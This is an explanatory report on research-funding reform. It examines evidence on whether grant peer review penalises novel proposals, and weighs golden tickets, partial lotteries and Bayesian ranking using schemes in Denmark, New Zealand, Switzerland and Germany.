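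When reviewers see each other's scores, the average for a proposal that divides them seems to fall only slightly. If two reviewers both give a proposal a 6, its average stays at 6. If they give it 8 and 4, the main estimates imply that the 8 falls to 7.24 and the 4 rises to 4.45, so the average drops from 6 to about 5.85. On the middle-score estimates, it drops only to 5.97.

A small shift can still change who wins when scores are close. Lane and colleagues examined 160 pairs in which the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. In these pairs, reviewers were nearly three times as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and 40% of the projects that would have won on the original scores lost their places. That is only four of ten projects in one competition and two of five in the other, and the projects in this subset had barely more than two scores each. Lane and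 colleagues didn't measure the projects' risk, so they can't show that the displaced projects were riskier than their replacements.

### How scientists treat disagreement when they choose

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 biomedical scientists who had won NIH grants to act as the official who decides which projects to fund. They ranked sets of four projects by funding priority. Each project had a real title and abstract and 30 invented reviewer scores. The NIH largely funds proposals in order of average score, so a scientist who endorsed that rule would have ignored the spread of the scores.

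The average score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, increased a project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points from a base of 33%. But between projects with equal averages, the scientists preferred the one with more disagreement. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) added 1.8 percentage points. Scientists would accept an average score 0.1 points lower for one extra unit of variance.

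The effect is modest but can change the order in which projects rank. Carson and colleagues compare two projects that both average 6.3 out of 9, with score variances of 3.3 and 9.5. Ranking by averages places both near the middle of the field. Ranking by the scientists' preferences would put the low-variance project at the 44th percentile and the high-variance one at the 63rd.

Low scores didn't carry extra weight either. Replacing a middling 5 with a 1 hurt a project about as much as replacing it with a 9 helped. This seems to contradict Lane and colleagues, but the tasks differed. Lane's reviewers had already committed to a score when they learned that they might have missed something, whereas Carson's participants were reading other people's scores and had no judgment of their own to defend. Reviewers may therefore dwell on faults while forming a score, yet tolerate disagreement when reading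 a finished set of scores.

Carson's participants also had no real money to distribute, and only 9% of the scientists contacted completed the study, so those who did may be unusually fond of risk. Their preferences aren't evidence about which projects would have succeeded.

Specialists were more tolerant of disagreement between reviewers than outsiders were. Scientists whose own research overlapped most with a project gave the most weight to variance in its scores, and those whose research was furthest from it gave variance almost no weight. This seems to conflict with the theory that specialists are more conservative, although a specialist could score proposals harshly and still want to fund one that divided other reviewers.

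Carson and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 250 other scientists each chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. The projects they dropped had lower average scores and more disagreement among reviewers than the ones they kept. When they could add a project instead, they showed no preference for projects with more disagreement. Tight budgets may make people more cautious, but a bigger budget wouldn't necessarily lead them to take more risks.

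### Averages and vetoes

Even if novel ideas rarely get uniformly high scores, simple arithmetic shows that ranking proposals by average score doesn't necessarily work against them. Carson and colleagues also repeat the common argument that it does, and that reform is needed because most funders rank proposals this way.

Suppose three reviewers independently score each proposal from 1 to 10. Scores average 6 for both conventional and divisive proposals, but the standard deviation is 1 for conventional proposals and 2 for divisive ones. A score of 4 or 8 is therefore common for a divisive proposal but unusual for a conventional one.

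The average of three scores varies less than a single score does, by a factor of √3. Its standard deviation is about 0.58 for conventional proposals and 1.15 for divisive ones. A funding line at 7.5 is then 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for the conventional type but only 1.3 for the divisive type. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, different rules give these results:

| Rule for passing | Conventional proposals | Divisive proposals |
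|---|---|---|
| Average score of at least 7.5 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Every reviewer gives at least 5 | 60% | 33% |
| At least one reviewer gives 9 or more | 0.4% | 19% |

Averaging greatly helps divisive proposals, because some of them happen to get three reviewers who love them. They have this advantage whenever the funding line is above the typical score, which it must be if most proposals are rejected, but the advantage would shrink with more reviewers. Under the second rule, divisive proposals do much worse because any one reviewer can veto them.

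Under averaging, disagreement alone doesn't create a penalty. A lower mean score can, but it has to be much lower. In this example, the divisive type would lose its advantage if its mean fell from 6 to 4.5. A veto creates a penalty even when the means are equal.

Few funders have a formal rule like the one in the second row, but a panel may behave as if it had one. Carson and colleagues cite Jerrim and de Vries (2020), who found that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from around 55% to around 25%, even when the other reviews were good. Plain averaging would also cause some of that fall, since a low score lowers the average, so the finding doesn't prove that panels treat a negative review as a veto.

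When the funding line is near the top of the scale, averaging can also let a single reviewer veto a proposal. If competition pushed the line up to 9.5 out of 10, a proposal with two 10s and an 8 would miss it. This doesn't seem to be usual at the NIH. In Carson and colleagues' reanalysis of scores from Pier and colleagues' close simulation of NIH review, projects at the 80th percentile averaged 7 out of 9. A proposal with two 9s and a 3 would have reached that average.

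It is also unclear whether novel proposals divide reviewers more than conventional ones do. Wang points out that reviewers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' study of 49 journals disagreed about as much over novel manuscripts as over conventional ones. In Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, however, riskier proposals got more widely spread scores. A rule that rewards disagreement could therefore select risky projects without selecting novel ones.

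### Golden tickets

A golden ticket, also called a wildcard or decisive vote, lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal whatever the others think. The last row of the table approximates this rule by assuming that reviewers use a ticket on any proposal they score at 9 or above. The rule strongly favours divisive proposals, but each still needs at least one reviewer who rates it highly. If novelty lowered every reviewer's scores, so that divisive proposals averaged 4.5, the share with at least one score of 9 or above would fall from 19% to under 4%.

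Tickets could save many proposals from rejection. Wang found that, in four sections of a Swiss National Science Foundation call, 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary.

The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, has used tickets since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme. Under the 2025 rules, set out in the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three of the panel's 21 members independently rate each application. Every member may cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund all the applications that receive one. The reviewers don't know who the applicants are. The foundation's *Villum Experiment* says this anonymity is meant to focus attention on the idea and free applicants from their past record.

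Grand Challenges, a family of research programmes linked to the Gates Foundation, has a similar rule. According to its *Grant Opportunities*, a single member of an "Innovation Panel" can mark a proposal for funding. Grand Challenges also describes a weaker version, in which one passionate reviewer can argue for letting an applicant submit a full proposal when the other reviewers would decline. This risks much less money, but the idea still has to pass the next round.

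*Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) distinguishes tickets used before reviewers know each other's opinions from tickets used during or after the panel discussion. Early tickets protect reviewers from social pressure, but they may go to proposals that would have won anyway. In the example above, a divisive proposal with one score of 9 would reach an average of 7.5 about 30% of the time without any ticket. Late tickets avoid this waste, but a reviewer who has just heard everyone else attack a proposal may be too embarrassed to back it.

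Nearly ten years after Villum began, nobody has published a comparison of the projects selected by golden ticket with those that another rule would have selected. According to Wang, the published study of Villum's decisive vote by Bloch and colleagues (2026) is based on interviews and surveys about how grantees see risk. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* concerns the opportunities and limits that Villum grantees experience. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) analysed 2,041 Villum Experiment applications for gender but not novelty.

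Even a striking success at Villum would be hard to attribute to the ticket. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes how the programme combines the ticket with anonymous applications and independent scoring. The programme also asks applicants for unorthodox ideas, which presumably changes what they submit.

The US National Science Foundation described a golden ticket in 2023, but Feliciani knew of no public report on its progress as of October 2025. Wang notes that the agency's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes trials. These trials may take a long time to produce an answer because, as Feliciani warns, few projects in any call will owe their funding to a ticket.

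The closest evidence on outcomes comes from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency where programme directors choose projects themselves. Wang cites Goldstein and Kearney (2024), who found that directors tended to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, without significantly reducing short-term performance. But a director who reads all the reviews and manages a whole portfolio has much more information than a reviewer with one ticket.

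### Is a lone supporter usually right?

The case for golden tickets depends on lone supporters knowing something that the average score does not reflect. Wang tested this with 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores.

Wang examined which rejected papers different selection rules would have accepted, and how often other researchers later cited those papers. To imitate a golden ticket, Wang ranked papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. The other rules included ranking papers by average score, highest score or score variance, and drawing lots among all the rejected papers.

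If the conference had rescued rejected papers equal in number to 10% of those it accepted, it could have chosen them by average score, by whether they had a lone supporter, or by lottery. The papers with the highest average scores later ranked 7.75 citation percentiles higher, on average, than those with a lone supporter (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Choosing papers with a lone supporter worked about as well as the lottery, to within five percentile points.

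Ranking by highest score beat the lottery, but the highest score gave no clear advantage once Wang adjusted for the average. It seems to work mainly because papers with a very high score also tend to have good averages. Ranking by variance did better than looking for lone supporters, but not clearly better than the lottery.

This somewhat weakens the case for golden tickets, though a grant competition could turn out differently. The conference reviewers were judging finished papers, not choosing one proposal to fund with a golden ticket. A reviewer who can guarantee funding for only one proposal may choose more carefully than one who gives a high score. Wang could also verify later citations for only 70% of the rejected papers.

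A bigger limitation is that percentiles understate the rare successes that golden tickets are supposed to find. A paper that launches a new field can't rank above the 100th percentile, so it counts for little more than a paper at the 95th. A rule that led to one such paper among many failures would score poorly on this measure.

Wang's result also doesn't show that funders can help novel research by funding proposals further down their existing rankings. If reviewers give novel proposals lower scores, a ranking by average score will include that penalty wherever the funder sets the cutoff.

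### Changing how reviewers score

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, golden tickets and lotteries don't fundamentally change how peer review works. A funder could instead change how it collects and combines reviewers' scores.

Funders could drop the discussion, as Villum has done. This might reduce reliability only slightly. Wang cites Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), who had two panels assess the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores agreed no better after discussion than the averages of their members' earlier scores did. Independent scoring would also stop reviewers from lowering their scores after seeing harsher ones. But it wouldn't remove a penalty already in the individual scores, and at Novo Nordisk it could close only the small gap that appeared after the panels met.

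Another option is to keep the average and add a small bonus for disagreement. Carson and colleagues applied their participants' preferences to four sets of scores and found that about 5% of funding decisions would change, or about 10% if they used only the preferences of scientists closest to the topic. A simpler version would use the spread of scores only to break ties. Neither change would affect many grants, and the newly funded proposals would be more divisive but not necessarily more novel.

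A more direct approach is to ask reviewers about risk and potential value separately. An overall score of 5 could describe a dull project that is certain to work or a long shot at something important, and the funder can't tell which. *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, the registration of a planned field experiment, raises this problem and proposes to test whether different ways of measuring reviewers' opinions can reveal risk aversion. It doesn't report any results yet. If reviewers can reliably separate risk from value, a funder could set aside money for long shots and choose them deliberately, instead of inferring from reviewers' disagreement that a project might be one.

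## What can a lottery do for novel research in principle?

These reforms still let reviewers' scores decide who wins. In a partial lottery, the scores stop mattering once a proposal has passed the quality threshold. If reviewers prefer conventional work, that should help novel proposals. But the draw itself doesn't favour novelty, so the benefit depends on which proposals the reviewers would otherwise have chosen.

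### Why a draw is neutral

When a funder draws from the whole fundable pool, every proposal in the pool has the same chance of winning. Before the review begins, a proposal's chance is therefore:

chance of a grant = chance of entering the pool × (number of grants ÷ number of proposals in the pool)

A proposal's novelty can affect the first term but not the second, so a lottery can remove a preference that reviewers would have applied when choosing among proposals in the pool, but not one they applied when deciding which proposals entered it.

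A hypothetical funder has 20 grants and 200 equally good proposals, 50 of them novel. Without a novelty penalty, novel proposals would win a quarter of the grants, or five on average. But the funder's reviewers prefer conventional work. Only 10 of the 50 novel proposals pass the threshold, compared with 50 of the 150 conventional ones, and the panel ranks only two novel proposals in the top 20.

If the funder draws 20 winners from the pool of 60 proposals, each has a one-in-three chance, and the 10 novel ones win 3.3 grants on average. In a lottery with bypass, the funder might pay for the top 10 outright, including one novel proposal, and draw the other 10 winners from the remaining 50. The nine novel proposals left in the draw each have a one-in-five chance and win 1.8 grants on average, which brings the total for novel proposals to 2.8.

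| How the funder chooses 20 winners | Novel proposals funded, on average |
|---|---|
| Panel ranking | 2 |
| Top 10 outright, then a draw for 10 grants | 2.8 |
| Draw from the pool of 60 | 3.3 |
| Any method with no novelty penalty | 5 |

Novel proposals lost three grants to the penalty, and the whole-pool draw recovers less than half of that loss on average. The rest of the loss happened at the threshold. The result of a single round also depends heavily on luck. With these numbers, about 28% of draws would fund two or fewer novel proposals, which is no better than the panel's ranking.

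A lottery can also work against novelty. If the same 60 proposals passed but the panel favoured novelty and ranked six novel ones in the top 20, a draw would cut the expected number of novel proposals funded from six to 3.3. This is plausible, since the journal editors in Teplitskiy and colleagues' study preferred novel manuscripts.

A funder therefore needs to know when its reviewers apply the penalty. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a small penalty appeared late, after the panels had met. At the European Research Council, it seems to appear early. According to *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), the bias there against applicants with very high-risk profiles arises mainly in the first stage, when panel members see only a brief project description and a CV. A lottery among the applicants who pass that stage would come too late to help many of those with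 very high-risk profiles.

Tie-break lotteries can do even less for novel research. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah applied the Swiss National Science Foundation's rule to 353 proposals from 2020. The rule funded 28% outright and sent less than 4% to the draw, which left about 13 proposals competing for seven of the roughly 106 grants. Even if several of the 13 were novel, the draw could hardly change the share of grants that went to novel research.

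A lottery keeps bad reasons out of a decision, which Stone calls a "sanitizing effect" in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*. It also keeps out good reasons, so the case for drawing lots is strongest where reviewers' remaining reasons are mostly bad.

### Drawing from everyone

Some advocates would go further and skip the quality threshold. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to reject a good original project or to fund a bad one. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* contrasts the views of Michael Polanyi, a scientist and philosopher, and Donald Gillies, a philosopher. Polanyi accepted that peer review would sometimes sacrifice a good original project to keep out "cranks and dabblers". Gillies thinks losing a rare, highly original success is far worse than occasionally funding a project that fails, and he favours random selection.

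Avin tested this idea in a computer simulation that represents possible projects as points on a map. Nearby points are similar projects, and a point's height is the importance of what the project would discover. When scientists finish a project, they try to move to the highest neighbouring point and apply for money again alongside newcomers. Under simulated peer review, the funder picks the projects that look most promising given what similar past projects found, while under a lottery every candidate has an equal chance. The map changes over time because a discovery makes similar work less valuable and a major one can open up a new area.

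On large maps, funding with a random element led to significantly more important discoveries than peer review. Avin's explanation is that explorers matter more when a small community has a lot of unexplored ground, and peer review favours people who stay close to what is already known.

The result supports lotteries only if real reviewers resemble the simulated ones, which are designed to rely on similar past work. All the simulated scientists are also equally able, which removes one of the main reasons for having reviewers. The simulated draw covers every candidate, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the partial lotteries that funders use, where reviewers can still exclude unfamiliar ideas before the draw.

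### What applicants might do differently

So far we have assumed that the applications stay the same, but people could submit different proposals if they know there will be a lottery. In the example with 200 proposals, the panel's ranking gives a novel proposal a 4% chance of winning and a conventional one a 12% chance. Under the whole-pool draw, the chances are 6.7% and 11.1%, so a conventional proposal is still more likely to win, but by a much smaller margin.

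If 30 of the 150 conventional applicants responded by submitting novel ideas instead, and pass rates stayed the same, the pool would contain 16 novel proposals and 40 conventional ones. Novel proposals would then win 5.7 grants on average, up from 3.3. This increase is larger than the increase from the draw itself.

Applicants may be holding back bold ideas. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* suggests that researchers may adjust to a perceived bias against high-risk proposals. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* makes a similar argument about journal papers, where authors may choose safe working assumptions because reviewers tend to support papers that share their own. Neither argument shows that a lottery would lead applicants to propose bolder ideas, so some funders have surveyed their applicants.

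A clear change in applications might have a cause other than the lottery. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) describes lotteries in two New Zealand programmes and one at the Volkswagen Foundation, all set up to encourage novel ideas. If such a programme attracts bolder proposals, the wording of the call may have had more effect than the lottery.

### Less effort spent on competing

Applicants might also spend less time polishing their proposals under a lottery. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) analyse this in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, using the economic theory of contests, in which people put effort into competing for a limited number of prizes. They cite a survey in which faculty at top US universities spent 19% of their available research time preparing grant proposals.

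In their model, a scientist has an idea of value *v* and chooses how strong a proposal, *x*, to write. A stronger proposal has a better chance of winning but takes more time away from research. The scientist picks the *x* that maximises:

(*v* + *v*₀) × chance of winning with *x* − (1 − *k*) × research lost to writing

Here *v*₀ is the private benefit of winning, such as prestige or promotion, and *k* is the share of their writing effort that scientists recover because writing sharpens their ideas. The funder wants good research but gains nothing from *v*₀ or from the proposals themselves.

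When grants are scarce, scientists with good ideas have to write ever stronger proposals to stand out. In the extreme case, where reviewers judge perfectly and the funder can support only one of a great many ideas, the effort wasted on proposals cancels the grant's entire value. Scientists put less work into proposals for a lottery, because the standard for entry is lower and a ticket is worth less than a grant. Gross and Bergstrom prove that a lottery among the best 30% of proposals yields the same net benefit per grant as a competition with enough money to fund all 30%.

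The example of 20 grants and a pool of 60 matches this case, with 10% of proposals winning and 30% entering the draw. Putting Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative parameters into the version of the model with perfect reviewers gives these results, on a scale where the best possible idea is worth 1:

| Per grant | Competition for the top 10% | Draw among the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the research | 0.84 | 0.73 |
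| Research lost to writing | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Net benefit | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Net benefit if winning also brings private rewards worth 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.03 |

The lottery funds worse projects on average but has a higher net benefit because scientists waste less time on proposals. In the last row, prestige makes them work so hard on proposals that the competition leaves science worse off overall. These figures only illustrate how the model works, since Gross and Bergstrom didn't derive the parameters from data. Reviewers' mistakes also reduce the waste, because scientists gain less from perfecting a proposal when reviewers can't tell the best ones apart.

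Gross and Bergstrom had no data comparing lotteries with competitions, but an Australian reform fits the idea that the stakes determine how much effort applicants put in. In 2014, the National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its project grant application, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals.

Gross and Bergstrom's model explains how a lottery could save effort, but it doesn't predict more novel research, because it holds the mix of ideas fixed. They acknowledge that a real lottery might attract people with unconventional views or put off those who do well under the current system.

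Their assumption that good ideas are easier to write up convincingly than poor ones is also doubtful for novel work. A good idea with no precedent may take more effort to defend than a familiar but mediocre one. If so, a competition would exclude some good novel ideas along with the bad ones, and a lottery's lower bar might readmit some of the good ones.

A lottery also leaves the rewards for finished research unchanged. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) models a scientific community that can see results but not effort or risk, so it cannot tell whether a project failed because the scientist took a risk or because they did not work hard. To encourage hard work, the community has to give larger rewards to scientists who publish than to those who don't, which also discourages risk. In one numerical example, the rewards that scientists would choose for themselves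 lead to 19% less scientific output than the maximum, because scientists take fewer risks and work less hard.

A funding lottery may encourage researchers to propose bolder projects, but winners still need publications to get their next job, which gives them a reason to do safer work with the money.

### When uncertainty justifies a draw

Uncertainty in scores, which funders often cite in defence of lotteries, isn't enough to justify one. Goldberg and colleagues prove that if a funder knows exactly how scores relate to true quality, including the probability of every error, some fixed choice always does at least as well as a draw. The value of a draw is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. If one proposal has a 51% chance of being better than another, the funder should pick it.

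The case for a draw is stronger when the funder can't put probabilities on the errors. Suppose it knows only that one proposal's quality lies between 5 and 8 and another's between 6 and 9. Whichever it picks, the other could be better. A coin toss guarantees an even chance of picking the better one, whatever their true quality. Goldberg and colleagues extend this reasoning to large competitions. Their algorithm maximises the number of truly top proposals a funder can expect to select in the worst case. The algorithm never selects a proposal while rejecting a clearly better one.

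The argument depends on the funder caring about the worst case. A funder willing to guess that the second proposal is probably better doesn't need the coin. But funders rarely have reliable estimates of reviewers' errors, and published estimates of the novelty penalty vary widely.

Goldberg and colleagues also suggest that funders could use evidence of prejudice, for example against highly original ideas, to decide how wide the ranges should be. If the novelty penalty might be anything from zero to two points, a novel proposal scored 6 could deserve anything from 6 to 8. A conventional proposal scored 7 would no longer be clearly better, and both could enter the draw. Unlike an ordinary lottery, this method would deliberately help novel proposals, but somebody would first have to decide which ones are novel. If the funder knew the penalty was exactly one point, it could add a point to each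 novel proposal's score and skip the draw.

A related problem is that a novel proposal just below the lottery's threshold has no chance of being funded, while one just above it may have a one-in-three chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, by the same researchers, tested two existing lottery designs on real reviews and found that changing a single review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

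The alternative they propose is a draw in which the chance of winning rises steadily with the score:

chance of winning = *w* × score + *b*, but never below 0 or above 1

The funder chooses the slope *w*, and *b* is set so that the chances add up to the number of grants. With *w* = 2 and *b* = −0.6, a score of 0.4 out of 1 gives a 20% chance and a score of 0.7 gives an 80% chance. A flat slope is close to a draw among all applicants, and a steep one is close to an ordinary ranking. A small novelty penalty would lower a proposal's chance a little instead of occasionally reducing it to zero. However, it would also lower the chances of many novel proposals that a uniform draw would have treated equally once they were in the pool.

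### What a funder might lose

A uniform draw ignores any information the scores contain about quality within the pool. Wang found that choosing rejected conference papers by their average score beat a lottery by 6.6 to 10.7 citation percentile points, depending on how many extra papers the conference could take. But that lottery included every rejected paper, whereas most funders draw only from proposals that reviewers consider good enough.

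Scores seem to predict much less among good grant proposals. Wang cites a study by Lauer and colleagues (2015) of 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. When one grant led to a paper in the top tenth for citations and another didn't, the first had the better review ranking only about 52% of the time. Wang also cites a separate study of 165 grants that fell below the institute's usual funding line but were funded through a temporary budget increase under the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act. These had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 grants above the line. Both studies cover only funded projects, so they don't show that scores are useless across a wide pool. They suggest that a draw near the funding line would lose little, at least in citations.

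Critics also worry that if luck picks the winner, applicants will have less reason to write an excellent proposal, and more people may apply. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the first effect is the intended benefit, because extra polish helps the applicant win without improving the research. The second effect could be expensive. If reviewers in the model are perfect, only people who expect to reach the pool apply, so a draw among the top 30% attracts three times as many applicants as a competition for the top 10%, and the model leaves out the cost of reviewing them. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* adds that the uncertainty may be worst for large research groups, because gaps in funding can do them disproportionate harm.

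Winning a grant by lottery may also carry less prestige than winning one in a competition. Gross and Bergstrom see this as a possible advantage, since universities might stop treating grants as a measure of merit and scientists would then waste less effort pursuing them. But a young scientist whose promotion committee still counts prestigious grants might reasonably apply elsewhere.

Funders also have reputations to protect. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that giving peer review a smaller role could damage public trust. In Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders*, one research leader says reviewers had to spend time weeding out projects bad enough to embarrass the organisation if they won.

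This caution could undo much of the benefit for novelty, because unusual ideas are more likely than familiar ones to look embarrassing. If cautious reviewers in the earlier example admitted only five novel proposals and 35 conventional ones, the draw would fund 2.5 novel proposals on average, compared with two under the panel's ranking.

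## What changed when funders in New Zealand, Switzerland and Germany drew lots?

Funders in these three countries have been drawing lots for years, and researchers have studied several of the schemes, mostly to find out whether applicants accepted the draw, who won, and what the process cost. None of the studies below compared the novelty of proposals chosen by lot with that of proposals chosen by reviewers, but the schemes' rules and figures show how much a draw could have changed.

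| Scheme | What the draw settled | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer Grants, New Zealand | Which 56 of 86 fundable proposals won, 2013 to 2019 | Applicants' opinions and the time they spent |
| Tie-break lottery, Switzerland | 4 of the 32 fellowships that panels had left to award, in a simulation | How accurately the method ranks proposals |
| "Experiment!", Germany | About half of the grants from 2017 | Winners' age, gender, opinions and publications |
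| "Night Science", Germany | Which 10 of 32 fundable proposals won in 2025 | Effects on creativity (study under way) |
| Lottery-first selection, Germany | Which 500 applicants could write a full proposal | Women's participation, costs and satisfaction |

### Explorer Grants in New Zealand

The Health Research Council of New Zealand (HRC) became the first major government funder to draw lots when it launched its Explorer Grants in 2013. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) explain that the grants are for early ideas that don't fit the council's other schemes, which require a clear rationale and supporting data. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000 over up to two years. The scheme accounted for about 2% of the council's annual spending.

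Under the rules Liu and colleagues describe, applicants submitted anonymous six-page proposals. Three panel members then voted yes or no on whether each idea was viable and potentially transformative, meaning it could radically change existing knowledge and wasn't simply the next step in current research. Proposals with at least two yes votes entered the fundable pool. Staff gave each proposal in the pool a random number in Excel and funded them from the lowest number up until the money ran out.

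Liu and colleagues give these figures for the first seven rounds:

| Year | Applications | Passed the panel | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 86 | 56 |

In 2016 and 2018 the council funded every proposal that passed the panels' review, so the draw had no effect. Over all seven rounds, the panels rejected 308 applications, and only 30 lost in the draw. Of all applications, 22% got into the pool, and 65% of those were funded.

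Any effect on novelty therefore depended mostly on the panel's vote. The vote may well have helped novel proposals, since the council told panel members to look for transformative ideas. But a majority vote also magnifies any reluctance to support them. If each member independently has a 40% chance of voting yes, a proposal passes 35% of the time. If novelty lowers that chance to 30%, the proposal passes only 22% of the time. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how novel the passing and failing proposals were, so it is unclear which effect was stronger.

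They did measure applicants' attitudes. The council emailed 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019, and 126 replied. Of these, 63% considered a draw acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. Only 40% supported using one for other types of grant, and 37% were against it. Several said they would accept a draw only among proposals of similar merit.

Winners were more likely than declined applicants to support the draw and to reply to the survey. Among those who applied before 2019, 61% of winners replied, compared with 24% of those the panel had declined. Of those who replied, 78% of winners and 44% of declined applicants found the draw acceptable. Adjusting for the different response rates would lower support among these earlier applicants from 55% to about 50%. The 2019 applicants are a better guide, because they replied before they knew their results and 68% of them took part.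 Of those 50 people, 37 found the draw acceptable.

Liu and colleagues also asked applicants whether the draw had changed their behaviour. Most (69%) said it hadn't affected how they approached or wrote the application, and 75% said it had made no difference to the time they spent, while 16% spent less and 5% more. The typical applicant spent about ten days on the application.

This will disappoint anyone who hoped a lottery would save applicants' time. Liu and colleagues suggest the reason is that applicants still had to convince a panel, which is plausible given that the panel rejected 78% of them. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a lottery saves effort by lowering the standard for entry, but the standard here wasn't low.

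The 69% figure is weaker evidence about novelty. A quarter of respondents said that the draw affected their approach, but this could mean many things. One knew that nobody would rank the proposals, and so concentrated on showing how the project met the criterion of being transformative. That might reflect a bolder idea or just a different way of presenting the same one. The survey also couldn't include scientists who might have applied under different rules. The scheme had used a draw from its first round, so there was no earlier version to compare it with.

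The scheme was still running in 2026. The HRC's *2026 Explorer Grants* says staff put the eligible applications in random order and fund them until the budget runs out. Reviewers now also consider whether a project advances Māori health. They score applications online and no longer meet to discuss them. According to the HRC's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), an application enters the pool if a majority of reviewers agree that it meets all three criteria.

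The same guidelines make the scheme less open to exploratory work. They exclude basic research that deals only with biological mechanisms, unless it shows a pathway to improving health or the health system. The council also gives priority to research with benefits for healthcare delivery or a route to commercialisation, among other goals. It considers government priorities and the balance of its portfolio when it makes the final funding decisions, which is somewhat inconsistent with a random draw.

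Two universities won at least 15 grants between them in 2026. The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) lists seven, and the University of Otago announced eight. The Otago projects vary a good deal. One tests the assumption that certain antimicrobial molecules work because they come from living things and not simply because of their chemistry. Another develops a mouth gel from mussel oil and looks more incremental, since it builds on the team's earlier laboratory results. Short public summaries are a poor basis for judging novelty, but a draw can only choose from the proposals that reviewers let through, and those may include fairly conventional work.

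### How the Swiss find their ties

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses a much more limited draw. Research Professional News reports that the SNSF tested tie-break lotteries in its postdoctoral mobility fellowships between 2018 and 2020, then extended them to all its funding schemes. The fellowships pay for junior researchers to spend two years in a research group abroad. The University of Zurich's Center for Reproducible Science says the lottery was combined with a statistical ranking method in 2022.

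Heyard and colleagues developed that method, called Bayesian ranking. It starts with the panel members' votes and treats each one as a sum:

score = average score of all proposals + quality of this proposal + leniency of this panel member + random error

If one member usually scores half a point below everyone else, a 4 from that member is roughly equivalent to a 4.5 from a typical colleague. This matters most when conflicts of interest keep some members from voting on some proposals, because a proposal shouldn't be at a disadvantage when its most generous judge can't vote.

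A computer then generates thousands of sets of quality values consistent with the votes and ranks the proposals within each set. A proposal's average position across the sets is its expected rank, and the range covering the middle half of its positions is its 50% credible interval.

The foundation sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. Proposals whose intervals overlap the line enter the draw. If no rejected proposal's interval reaches the line, no draw is needed.

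Heyard and colleagues tried this on the votes from the fellowship call of February 2020. The panels had discussed 79 proposals in the middle group and had money for 32 of them:

| Panel | Discussed | Grants available | Proposals in the draw | Grants settled by the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Social sciences | 18 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology | 18 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine | 14 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
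| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 18 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In this simulation of what the method would have recommended, the draw would have settled one in eight of these grants. About 10% of the proposals under discussion would have entered a draw, compared with less than 4% when Goldberg and colleagues applied the foundation's rule to its 2020 project proposals. One reason is that the fellowship panels had already set aside the clearly good and clearly bad proposals and were discussing only the ones in between. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, panel members' scores had a reliability of 0.31 to 0.50 for the fellowships and 0.82 to 0.85 for the project grants, where the data included the strongest and weakest proposals.

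Heyard and colleagues also compared Bayesian ranking with simple averaging, using invented proposals whose true ranks they knew. With ten assessors and 50 proposals, Bayesian ranking reduced the typical error from about 2.1 places to 1.9. The gain is modest but worthwhile, since a computer does most of the extra work.

They didn't test whether the method helps novel proposals, and there is reason to doubt that it does. The model corrects for individual panel members who score strictly, but it can't correct for a bias that the whole panel shares. If every member takes half a point off novel proposals, the model will give those proposals lower estimates, and most of them will fall too far below the line to enter the draw.

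A proposal that divides the panel gets no special treatment either. In the simple version that Heyard and colleagues recommend, random error is equally large for every proposal, so disagreement over one proposal doesn't widen its interval. They also tested versions that let the error vary between proposals. In those, a divisive proposal would generally have a wider interval. This would give it a better chance of entering the draw if it scored below the funding line, but would also make it more likely to end up in the draw if its score would otherwise have secured a grant.

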